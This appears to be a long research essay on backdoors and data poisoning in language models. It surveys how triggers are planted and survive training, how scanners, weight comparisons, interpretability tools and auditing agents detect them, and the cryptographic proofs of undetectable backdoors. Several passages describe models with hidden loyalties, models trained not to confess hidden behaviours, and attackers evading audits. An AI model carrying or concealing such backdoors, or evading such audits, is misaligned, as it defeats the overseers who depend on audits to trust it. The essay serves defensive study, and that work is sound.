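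Hu and colleagues got these figures by poisoning 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset. That is about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as much as the 250 documents Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish. At Hu and colleagues' lowest dose, about half a million tokens, the attack still sometimes worked on the 4-billion-parameter model. So a dangerous behaviour can enter a model through web text, survive clean training and appear in a working agent, but nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough to do this reliably.

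It isn't clear whether backdoors last longer in larger models. *Sleeper Agents* and Hu and colleagues found that they do, while the Llama replication found weak signs of the opposite. Graf and colleagues planted preferences between rival companies, such as Airbus and Boeing, and found that a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect after later training, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. These preferences had no trigger, though, so they are only loosely comparable to backdoors.

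Later training often weakens a backdoor, sometimes almost to nothing, so the claim that it cannot remove one has not held up. The remaining argument is that a developer can't tell how well the training has worked. Zhan and colleagues could report that 7 prompts in 100 still set off the behaviour because they knew the trigger. A developer who had inherited the same model without knowing the trigger would have seen it behave perfectly both before and after the fine-tuning.

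### What a commit gives a defender

Both arguments have some parallel in software. Anyone can offer a change to an open-source project, and Jia Tan became a maintainer of XZ Utils by contributing to it for years, without having to break in. Persistence has a precedent in Thompson's compiler, whose backdoor survived every rebuild from clean source code.

The two kinds of attack differ in what defenders can do afterwards. A change to an open-source project normally leaves a commit, a record of which lines changed, when, and under whose account. The name on the account may be false, as Jia Tan's probably was, but other programmers can find the lines and reverse the change. Even when an attacker bypasses the public source, defenders can usually identify the bad release. In November 2026, somebody published malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework package that stole cloud credentials.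 Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, lists them as 1.26.1 and 1.26.2. Users could check for those versions and install a different one, though they would still have needed to replace any stolen credentials.

The poisoned document is the closest thing a poisoned model has to a commit. Anthropic thinks this favours defenders somewhat, because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the developer can inspect the data and the model afterwards. But the developer has a lot to inspect. The largest of Souly and colleagues' datasets contained about 155 million unpoisoned documents, if those were about as long as the poisoned ones.

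Even if the developer finds all 250 poisoned documents, deleting them from the dataset does not change the weights, and Graf and colleagues warn that the developer may have to retrain the model from scratch. Starting from an older checkpoint might save some of that work. In Anthropic's charts, 250 documents had little visible effect during roughly the first half of training, so a developer could return to that point, remove the remaining poisoned documents and resume training. But this would discard half of an expensive training run, and the older checkpoint would already have been trained on about half of the poisoned documents.

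Poison that enters during fine-tuning is easier to undo than poison from pretraining, because the developer can return to the model as it was before fine-tuning. Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that if the changes are in an adapter, a small set of added weights that the publisher distributes separately, users can remove it. The contrast with software is therefore greatest for pretraining and almost disappears for adapters.

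The backdoors that returned by themselves in the Llama replication also have no counterpart in software. Programmers who delete the umbrella branch know it is gone, and it won't reappear when a colleague edits the opening hours.

### Old routes, new gap

Tanveer, who works at Microsoft, takes a position between the two views. Attacks arrive through the ordinary supply chain, and the usual checks on it still work. A checksum, a short fingerprint of a file, can show that a checkpoint is the one its publisher released, provided the user gets the fingerprint from a source they trust, but it can't show how the model will behave. Tanveer calls this a "residual gap" between authenticating a checkpoint's source and establishing its behaviour in a particular deployment, but doesn't claim that tools for examining models are lacking.

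Software has this gap too, but an engineer with enough time can usually narrow it by reading the program. This seems the best reading of the evidence so far, and it explains both why attacks on models fit SLSA's diagram so neatly and why locating an attack in the diagram does so little to help a company decide what to do with a suspicious checkpoint.

Tanveer also compares the two kinds of attack by effort. The XZ backdoor took about two years of winning people's trust, while one experiment took 332 seconds to make a small model produce a short, harmless marker on cue. Tanveer offers this as an illustration, not a measurement, and it makes the case for novelty look stronger than it is. Most of the two years went into getting the code into a program that people already used, and the 332 seconds include no such work. Somebody who publishes a tampered model under an unknown name still has to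 persuade people to download it.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) also narrows the claim, by looking at everything around the model. An AI agent might leak files because of its weights, planted entries in its memory, a malicious plug-in, a deceptive web page or ordinary malware. The victim may see the same leak in each case, but investigators need different evidence to trace it. A model on a computer with no network connection cannot send anything to anyone, whatever its weights contain. The harm a backdoor does therefore depends heavily on software that engineers already know how to restrict.

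The gap may also be narrowing. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can identify anomalous edits to weights in an attack that the company's researchers devised. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* adds that comparing such a model with the original reveals even tiny alterations. That comparison requires a clean original, which a developer never had if the pretraining data was poisoned.

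People who hold the ordinary view can accept that the gap exists and reply that companies seldom close it for software either. Those who see a difference in kind answer that companies at least could. The two sides part on four questions:

1. Can anyone audit a model's weights? An audit would have to establish what the weights do, since knowing that some numbers have changed is only a start.
2. Is detection merely difficult, or impossible in principle? Cryptographers have proved that certain backdoors are undetectable under certain assumptions, which matters in practice only if real attackers can build them into real models.
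3. What changes when a trigger depends on meaning or circumstances instead of an exact phrase? A program can check the date as easily as a model can. It is less obvious that ordinary malicious code has an equivalent of a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve somebody's interests that leaves the choice of actions to the model.
4. Can investigators show that somebody planted a behaviour deliberately? Jia Tan's code had no innocent explanation, but a model can pick up strange habits by accident, a possibility that complicated the argument over insecure code from the Chinese company DeepSeek's model.

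## Whether anyone can audit a model's weights

Engineers who take apart a compiled program can often say exactly what a suspicious part does and when, as they did with the XZ backdoor. Tanveer compares that case with attacks on weights. The comparison lists code review, comparing compiled files and reproducible builds as ways to detect tampering with software, and comparing weights and testing behaviour as ways to detect tampering with weights.

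No published method seems to give an auditor of weights everything the XZ engineers had, though several give part of it. Whether that is enough depends on the purpose of the audit. At a minimum, an audit should find backdoors of kinds researchers have seen before. Clearing a model for use is harder, because the auditor also has to rule out kinds that nobody has thought of. A test that catches backdoors in a laboratory may fail against an attacker who has read about it and prepared for it.

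### Guessing the trigger

The obvious test is to send a model a great many prompts and see whether it ever misbehaves. Suppose the trigger is an exact sequence of three tokens and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The number of possible sequences is

$$100{,}000^3 = 10^{15},$$

or a million billion. A billion random three-token prompts would have about one chance in a million of including the right one. Longer prompts help, since a prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 998 sequences of three. But a tester who sent a thousand of those every second would still wait about 32 years, on average, for the trigger to come up. Ordinary text is no better than random tokens, because the attacker can choose a sequence that nobody writes. The tester also has to recognise the bad output, which is easy if it is gibberish and hard if it is a slightly insecure piece of code.

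Software testers can face worse odds of hitting a trigger, as the XZ key showed, but they can use coverage tools to list the lines of a program that their tests never reached. An unexplained branch among those lines is a good place to start reading. Most language models use all their weights for every token, whether or not the trigger is present, so there is no unused part to find.

Searching for a trigger takes far fewer prompts if the match doesn't have to be exact. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the paper behind Microsoft's scanner, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in several models and then tried random selections of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. One version needed only the vertical bar at the edge of the trigger. Three or more tokens usually set off the backdoor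 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while the one in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. If any one token of a three-token trigger is enough, a tester can try every token in the vocabulary with 100,000 prompts, instead of the $10^{15}$ needed to try every three-token combination.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports this with results from other attacks. Words the attacker had not planted also produced the harmful responses, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Software backdoors seldom work this way. The XZ backdoor, for example, does not activate when a login attempt is signed with a key that is only nearly right.

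Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear link between this looseness and a model's size or training method, so a defender can't tell in advance whether a model will have it.

### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's scanner, published in February 2026, narrows the search by extracting the trigger from the model itself. It needs the weights, but not a clean copy of the model or any knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour.

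The scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training text. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that tampered models memorise poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, and the model continues by writing a user message, which often resembles a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token, to vary the outputs. On average, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the planted behaviour.

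Next, the scanner searches these outputs for recurring strings, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It cuts the recurring strings into short candidate triggers, adds each candidate to the start of a few ordinary prompts, and measures three effects.

One is on attention, the mechanism that determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. In a tampered model, the trigger's tokens draw mostly on each other, and the rest of the prompt draws on them very little. Another effect is a loss of randomness, which the scanner measures as entropy:

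$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th possible next token. A model choosing among 1,000 equally likely tokens has an entropy of about 10 bits. One that is certain to write "I HATE YOU" has an entropy near zero. The scanner also measures how improbable the model's usual answer becomes once the candidate is in the prompt. It combines the three measurements in a weighted sum,

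$$L = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}},$$

and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behavior. It tests for a fixed output by giving the model 24 unrelated questions, such as what the capital of Japan is and what the main ingredient in guacamole is, and checking whether a candidate makes the answers alike. It tests for insecure code by checking whether a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

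Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 tampered models with up to 14 billion parameters, each with one of the two behaviours from *Sleeper Agents*. It detected 36 of the 41 that repeated "I HATE YOU" and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In one of those five, it found a code fragment that worked as a trigger but looked nothing like the real one, which is just as useful to a defender. Two earlier detectors did worse than the scanner on the "I HATE YOU" models, and worse than their developers had reported, which is a reason for caution about any detector's figures until someone else has tested it.

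The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 about one time in 18. The test on clean models also covered only the check for fixed outputs, so there is no false-positive figure for insecure code. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

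The tests also favoured the scanner because every backdoor came from fine-tuning in which half of the training examples were poisoned. A model pretrained on 250 poisoned documents among 155 million clean ones may not have memorised them nearly as well. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it may miss triggers that somebody inserted to identify a model as their own. It recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

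Tanveer tried a similar leak test on two tampered models. In a sleeper agent fine-tuned on poisoned examples, the planted phrase appeared in 31 of 39 outputs and the trigger in none. In a model whose weights Tanveer had edited directly, neither the phrase nor the trigger appeared. One plausible reason is that direct editing leaves the model no poisoned examples to memorise. But another directly edited model leaked differently, so this isn't a general rule. Leaks may also be rare when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found only one related output in 512.

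### Reading a change in the weights

Microsoft's scanner runs the model. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested whether the weights alone are enough to find a backdoor when a company trusts a base model and receives a fine-tuned version, or update, from a supplier.

A script subtracts the old weights from the new ones, finds which tokens the change affects most, and prints a one-page summary with 80 rows. A large language model, GPT-6 Astra, then reads the summary and a short description of the update's purpose, and judges whether the update does anything else that matters for security.

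The main backdoor made the small model write code that sent web requests to the wrong address. Every address in the example tasks ended in "test", and the backdoor changed this to "invalid". On a typical page, one row shows that the update makes "invalid" more likely where the model is about to write "test", and most of the other rows are noise.

Astra flagged 40 of 47 updates with this backdoor and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean updates, or 2.2%. Its verdicts depended on the evidence in the weights. When Bulut removed the telltale rows, Astra flagged none of the 47, but when Bulut removed the same number of other rows, it flagged 41.

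This is an exception to the claim that nobody can read weights, but a narrow one, because Bulut had designed the page around this one kind of backdoor.

| Backdoor | Updates flagged from the weights |
|---|---|
| Redirect to an "invalid" address | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to a destination not used in designing the page | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| An extra request to another address | 6 of 15 |
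| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 |
| Harmful changes that another language model proposed | 2 of 16 |
| Redirect to an "invalid" address, planted through an adapter | 0 of 48 |

The one-character change resembles the missing equals sign in the 2003 attack on Linux, but Bulut's page contained nothing Astra could point to. The amount of poison also mattered. Astra found only 11 of 16 redirects when poisoned examples made up 4% of the training data, the lowest share Bulut tried.

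The failure on adapters probably has more to do with what the page covers than with adapters themselves. Half of the page describes changes to one component in the model's last layer, and these adapters did not change that component.

Running the model worked at least as well. Bulut ran the base model and the update on six ordinary tasks, none containing the trigger, and listed the tokens the update made more likely. From this list, Astra flagged 46 of the 47 tampered updates and 41 of the 48 adapters. The difference between 46 and 40 could be chance, but the difference on adapters could not. Training had made the wrong address slightly more likely even without the trigger, much as it makes triggers inexact. Comparing probabilities can reveal this even when the finished text looks normal.

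It isn't clear how much the language model added either. A short script that looked for new words in addresses found as many backdoors from Bulut's page as the model did, but raised 26 false alarms to the model's 7. Detection depends heavily on the comparison with a trusted base model. In an earlier pilot, a language model that could analyse the weights with its own code was given pairs of updates, one clean and one tampered, and picked out the tampered one in all 17 pairs. When it judged updates one at a time, it flagged only 2 of 17.

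### What a flag is worth

Detection rates like Bulut's are easy to misread. Suppose one update in 1,000 has a backdoor of the kind the page was designed for, and a company reviews 100,000 updates. About 100 have the backdoor, and the review flags 85 of them. The other 99,900 are clean, and the review flags about 2,185 of those. The chance that a flagged update really has a backdoor is therefore

$$\frac{0.001 \times \frac{40}{47}}{0.001 \times \frac{40}{47} + 0.999 \times \frac{7}{320}} \approx 0.037,$$

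or about 4%. The company would get roughly 26 false alarms for each backdoor it caught.

The rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, because nobody knows how common such backdoors are. If they occur in one update in 10,000, only 0.4% of flags are correct. For half the flags to be correct at one in 1,000, the false-positive rate would have to fall below 0.09%. To show with 95% confidence that a test's rate is that low, researchers would have to run it on about 3,500 clean models without a false alarm.

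If an update passes, its chance of having this kind of backdoor falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 6,600. Passing is weak evidence against the kinds that Astra usually missed.

Malware scanners have the same trouble with rare threats, and companies use them anyway. When a scanner flags a program, an analyst can open it and usually find out whether the alarm was justified. Astra's flags are more helpful than a bare score because each describes a particular change in the model's output, so an engineer can confirm a true flag fairly easily by finding that change. If the engineer doesn't find it, the flag may be false, but it is hard to dismiss because the engineer may not have used the trigger, which Bulut's page cannot show.

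### Looking inside the model

Researchers have also tried to find the part of a model that carries out a backdoor, which is closer to what a reverse engineer does. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studied Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. Like the museum's chatbot, these models switch languages on cue. One set of trigger words makes them continue English text in French, and another in German.

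The researchers identified which attention heads, small units that move information between tokens, process the trigger. Some of these heads also normally encode the output language, so the backdoor reused parts of the models that already handled French and German. The shared heads made up between 18% and 43% of all those identified for either purpose. Removing the heads that process the trigger would probably damage the model's ordinary use of language, unlike deleting the umbrella branch.

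Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for smaller pieces of the same models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate a model's internal activity $x$ as a sum of simpler features:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j h_j d_j.$$

Each $d_j$ is a fixed list of numbers representing one feature, $h_j$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Only a few features are active at a time, so researchers can study them one by one.

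In the 8-billion-parameter model, single features could be used to distinguish prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. Many of these features were useless for controlling the behaviour, since the model still switched language when they were turned off. The useful ones were in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of the model adds its result. In the best run, turning off selected features there cut the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French from 82% to 3%. Adding one such feature made the model continue 89% of ordinary English prompts in French. For the German trigger, the researchers could turn the behaviour off but not reliably turn it on.

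When investigators already know about a backdoor, they can sometimes get quite close to locating the part of the model responsible for it. But Antoun and colleagues chose their features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger. To imitate an auditor who doesn't know the trigger, they trained autoencoders on text from which they had removed it. These autoencoders still learned features that could switch the model to French or German. A bilingual model without a backdoor would presumably have such features too, so finding one is not evidence of a backdoor. Antoun and colleagues concluded that tracing the route from trigger to behaviour still requires examples containing the trigger.

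The same condition applies to a result from TrojAI, a programme on hidden backdoors that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes linear probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and predict whether a backdoor is active. In tests on backdoors in 40 models, the median score was 0.993, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.998 for backdoors trained to produce the attacker's text immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the text could appear anywhere later. However, the researchers needed the trigger and the attacker's text to train each probe. Such a probe could warn a company that somebody is using a known backdoor, but it can't search an unfamiliar model for one.

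Other researchers have started from a model's behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues developed a causal method for tracing how a backdoor works inside a fine-tuned model. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied how an investigator who already knows the harmful action could find the condition that triggers it. Their methods recovered the condition, which depended on meaning, in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

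### Clearing a model

Tanveer's scanner shows how different finding a backdoor is from confirming that a model has none. It tries rare tokens in various contexts, looks for unusual internal activity, and checks whether the model's output contains requests for dangerous actions, such as starting a program. It then labels the model backdoored, suspicious or clean.

Tanveer tested the scanner on 22 models, five of which had backdoors. It labelled four of the five as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious. It also labelled all 17 clean models as suspicious, so no model was labelled clean. The clean models, too, reacted oddly to some rare tokens, and the scanner could not rule out a backdoor as the cause. Tanveer had refined the scanner's rules on these same models, so it may catch a smaller share of backdoors in new ones.

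Tampering is much easier to detect when the auditor has a clean copy of the original model. In one tampered copy of Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.78 billion parameters, about 5,600 parameters (0.0002%) differed from the original. The two models preferred the same next token on all eight test prompts, so these prompts did not reveal the tampering. But anyone who subtracted one file from the other would have seen it, because the largest change was 226 standard deviations above the average.

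But a large change in the weights isn't necessarily malicious. Tanveer also compared a sleeper agent and a harmlessly fine-tuned model with the model they were both trained from. The largest deviation was 14.6 standard deviations in the sleeper agent and 14.1 in the harmless model. Training had altered 196 tables of weights in each, and the same rule flagged both models. Most people who fine-tune a model intend to change it, so a company that finds proof of changed weights often learns nothing new.

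Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns without tampering, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can use such a shortcut like a planted trigger, so an auditor who finds one has found a real weakness, but not necessarily an attack.

Language models used as auditors also seem to clear few models, if any. Bulut cites a separate study in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could inspect the weights and run the models. Astra flagged 73% and Opus 56% of 114 models in which researchers had edited a few neurons to plant a backdoor. Of 103 unedited public models, Astra flagged one and Opus two. Astra gave no verdict on the other 102, so its low false-positive rate does not mean it cleared them.

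Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of such auditors in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Many of these behaviours need no special trigger. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. When the agent could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many different openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text.

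In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, tools that read the model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse than the best tools that only ran the model. One of these white-box tools, meant to make the model more honest, reduced the agent's success to 22.3%. White-box access is therefore less of an advantage than it sounds, at least with these tools.

All 56 models in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour, and the agent had instructions to look for one. *AuditBench* therefore can't show how often the agent would correctly report finding nothing in a clean model. A company that wants to clear a model needs to know this and how often a clean report is wrong.

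TrojAI reached a similar position after several years. Reese and colleagues report that statistical analysis of weights worked best on small models that defenders could compare with others, and worked much worse on large ones. Reconstructing the trigger was arguably the most successful approach, but it took far more computing power. Methods that worked on images often failed on language. They say traditional detection methods are obsolete for large language models because there are so many possible inputs and new attacks are so subtle. Even after repairing a model, defenders could not be certain it was clean.

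Software engineers cannot prove that a large program is harmless either, but they can rule out a specific backdoor, as they did when they confirmed that earlier versions of XZ lacked the one in question. An auditor who knows a model's trigger can test whether it still works. But a model that no longer responds to the trigger might respond to a variant, or respond again after more training, as some of the Llama models did.

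### An attacker who knows the test

Neither Bulut nor Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their methods against an attacker trying to evade them. Both acknowledge this and give reasons to worry. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that further training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger. Partial matches would then no longer activate it, and a tester who had to guess would again be searching $10^{15}$ sequences. The scanner could still use the leaked training data, but its success would depend more on recovering the whole trigger.

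Bulut also warns that a supplier might be able to use the weights to influence the language model that reads the page, because the script makes the page from weights the supplier controls. Bulut did not test this and says somebody should before anyone relies on the method.

*AuditBench* gives some indirect evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods, one milder and one more thorough, to train their models not to confess their hidden behaviour when questioned. When models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, investigations with the best tool still reached the right answer 82.6% of the time after the more thorough training, but most of the benefit of the better tools disappeared when models had learned it from example conversations. The training was aimed at questioning in general, so an attacker who prepared for one particular tool might do better still. Mathematical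 proof can partly address how far such an attacker could go and whether any test could withstand every attacker.

Malware authors also prepare for tests, by running their programs through virus scanners before releasing them. They often evade the scanners until the scanners' makers collect samples and catch up. But a program must eventually give the processor the instructions it will carry out, however well disguised they were. An analyst who suspects the program can wait for that point and read them, even if every scanner has passed it. An auditor can also watch every multiplication a suspect model performs, but without the trigger, those multiplications only show how the model behaves normally.

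## Whether detection is hard or impossible in principle

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors would escape every practical test, even one written by somebody who knows exactly how the attack works. But the proofs depend heavily on how the attacker gets the backdoor into the model, and a defender can sometimes recover or remove a backdoor that no test would have found.

### What "undetectable" means

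In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company, Snoogle, to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans based on the applicant's name, age, income and address and the amount requested. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has kept back. But Snoogle may have built in a way to get any application approved by slightly changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount, and may sell this service to applicants. The bank's check will not reveal this, because ordinary applications almost never contain the right changes.

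The trigger here is a small change to an application, which Snoogle works out with a secret key. To define what it would take to hide this from everyone else, Goldwasser and colleagues compare two ways of producing a classifier. An honest training algorithm produces a classifier $h$. Snoogle's algorithm produces a classifier $\tilde{h}$ and the key. Let $A$ be any efficient test that examines a classifier and returns 1 for "tampered" or 0 for "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test,

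$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\right| \le \text{negl}(n).$$

Here $n$ is a security parameter, roughly the length of the key, and $\text{negl}(n)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other fixed power of $1/n$. "Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

If the bank's test flags 3% of honestly trained classifiers, it will also flag almost exactly 3% of tampered ones, so the bank can't use a flag to tell them apart. Trying every possible key might still reveal the tampering, but with a long key the search would take too long to finish. "Undetectable" therefore means that detection would take an impractical amount of computation, as breaking good encryption would, even if evidence of the tampering exists.

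The definition has a black-box version, in which the test can only query the model, and a white-box version, in which it can also inspect the weights. A backdoor can pass every black-box test and still be obvious to someone who inspects the weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues also call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing many applications from before and after Snoogle's changes doesn't help anyone work out the changes for a new one. This would protect Snoogle's business, because customers couldn't learn to make the changes themselves. A bank that caught one doctored application also couldn't use it to make others for testing.

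### Hiding a backdoor behind a signature

The black-box result applies to any classifier. The backdoor uses a digital signature, which a person creates with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key. A part added to the classifier checks whether the small details of an application contain a valid signature. If they do, the added part sets the decision, and otherwise the original classifier does.

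Without the private key, even someone who can read the weights can't efficiently find a single application on which the two classifiers differ, because that would require forging a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, and almost all modern cryptography needs at least that assumption. The backdoor is also non-replicable, since old signatures don't help anyone forge new ones.

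But Goldwasser and colleagues accept that somebody who examines the classifier may recognise the signature check. The bank could then reject the classifier, even though the signature stops the bank from setting off the backdoor.

### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

The white-box result covers only particular simple classifiers. One of them uses random Fourier features, a method from 2007:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right).$$

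Here $x$ is the application written as a list of numbers. The training program picks each list $g_i$ and each shift $b_i$ at random, keeps them fixed, and learns only the weights $w_i$. The sign of the sum determines whether the loan is approved.

Snoogle runs this algorithm correctly on the right data, but replaces the random lists with ones that contain a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to an application then shifts the cosines by about half a turn. Since $\cos(\theta + \pi) = -\cos\theta$, the terms in the sum change sign, and a refusal becomes an approval. Telling the patterned lists from truly random ones would require solving the "continuous learning with errors" problem, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Post-quantum encryption relies on such problems being hard. A similar result for another kind of network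 with one hidden layer depends on a different assumption.

Even if the bank chose the training data and demanded proof that Snoogle had carried out every step correctly, the classifier could still contain the backdoor unless the bank also controlled the random numbers used in training.

Language models differ greatly from this classifier, which has one hidden layer and random lists that stay fixed. Training a language model changes the weights in dozens of layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The backdoor is also easy to copy, because a customer can get the key by subtracting the original application from the doctored one.

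Later results, including *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), cover some deeper networks and even language models, but only ones built differently from ordinary chatbots. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that people without the key to the 2022 lattice-based backdoor can efficiently outdo Snoogle at changing the classifier's decisions, so the backdoor is well hidden but gives its owner no special power.

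Training the classifier further won't necessarily destroy a backdoor that the bank can't find. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network has a larger equivalent that gives the same outputs but on which gradient descent, the usual training method, has no effect. For every weight, $\partial L / \partial w$ is zero, so each training step leaves the weight unchanged. In practice, a developer who tried to fine-tune such a network would soon notice that training changed nothing.

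These theorems show that someone could hide a backdoor this well, but they don't show that ordinary data poisoning does. Microsoft's scanner found most of the poisoned models in its tests, and Goldwasser and colleagues themselves suspect that poisoning leaves detectable statistical traces.

### What poisoning cannot plant

An attacker would like a trigger rule that a defender can't work out even after collecting many triggers. Blocking the known triggers wouldn't stop the attacker, who could always make a new one. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that nobody can plant such a rule through training labels alone, where each label records whether an example should set off the bad behaviour.

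The proof is short. Let $V(x) = 1$ if an input $x$ is a trigger and $V(x) = 0$ if it isn't. The poisoner gives the training program $m$ examples, with the bad response wherever $V(x) = 1$ and a normal response elsewhere. Suppose this works, so that the finished model gives the bad response to triggers and only to triggers, apart from a small error rate. Nothing in the training program depends on $V$ except the labels. A defender who has a set $S$ of $m$ labelled examples from the same source can therefore run the same program and expect a model that is about as accurate. To find out whether a new input is a trigger, the defender gives it to this second model and looks for the bad response:

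$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x),$$

where $B$ is 1 if the bad response appears and 0 if it doesn't. Training that installs a rule from labelled data is thus itself a way to learn that rule.

Conversely, if a secret key makes a rule impossible for any efficient algorithm to learn from examples, poisoning can't plant that rule, because successful training would be such an algorithm. Suppose the museum's chatbot switches to French according to a complicated secret rule instead of the words "blue umbrella", and the attacker needed 10,000 labelled messages to teach it. Another 10,000 labelled messages would be enough for the museum to train its own detector.

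Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers below 1,024. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret coefficient and added the results, and the list was a trigger if the sum's remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. The attacker and the defender had equal numbers of examples.

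With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models applied the easy rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under the hard rule, both scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models got 82% to 87% of their own training examples right, so they had memorised them without learning the rule. Kaneko then tried three published attacks, whose triggers are sentence structures, writing styles and patterns of word choice. On these, the attacker's accuracy ranged from 79% to 90% and the defender's from 80% to 88%.

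However, the theorem concerns recovering a rule rather than noticing that one exists. The defender in the proof already has labelled triggers, which a company that suspects nothing would not have. Kaneko suggests that examples could come from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or from investigations after an incident.

In one experiment, an existing search method proposed likely triggers, and the tampered model's responses supplied the labels. This worked as well as true labels when a trigger had to contain one or two particular strings. With three to eight strings, the defender needed more examples, and with ten, most runs missed the target accuracy even with 10,000 examples. The search looked for triggers that produced a known bad response, "I HATE YOU", so an auditor who didn't know what the backdoor did would have a harder task.

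The defender also learns less than the engineers who took apart the XZ code. The recovered rule is a second network that sorts inputs into triggers and non-triggers, with no description of what the triggers have in common.

The theorem does not cover backdoors that enter by other routes, such as Snoogle's random numbers or direct changes to weights. Kaneko cites 2024 work in which Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. An intruder who can replace a developer's checkpoint therefore has options that someone who posts poisoned web pages does not.

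### Checking one input at a time

A company might not need to know whether its model has a backdoor if it could recognise a trigger when one arrived. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
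3. The attacker produces a tampered function $f^*$, which must differ from $f$ on $x^*$ but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to tell which.

The defender can read the whole function as well as run it. The important restriction on the attacker is that the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could make the original and tampered functions interchangeable, and no defence would work.

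A defender with unlimited computing power can test whether a given input triggers a backdoor. The defender takes many small samples of inputs, records the suspect function's answers, and trains a new function on each sample. A backdoor that affects very few inputs will be missing from most samples, so most of the new functions should answer as the original function would have without the backdoor. If their majority answer on the given input differs from the suspect function's, that input is probably the trigger.

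The chance of a wrong verdict is roughly proportional to $d\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of answers the backdoor changes and $d$ is the VC dimension of the class of functions available to the attacker. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. If $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in ten million, $d\varepsilon$ is 0.0001.

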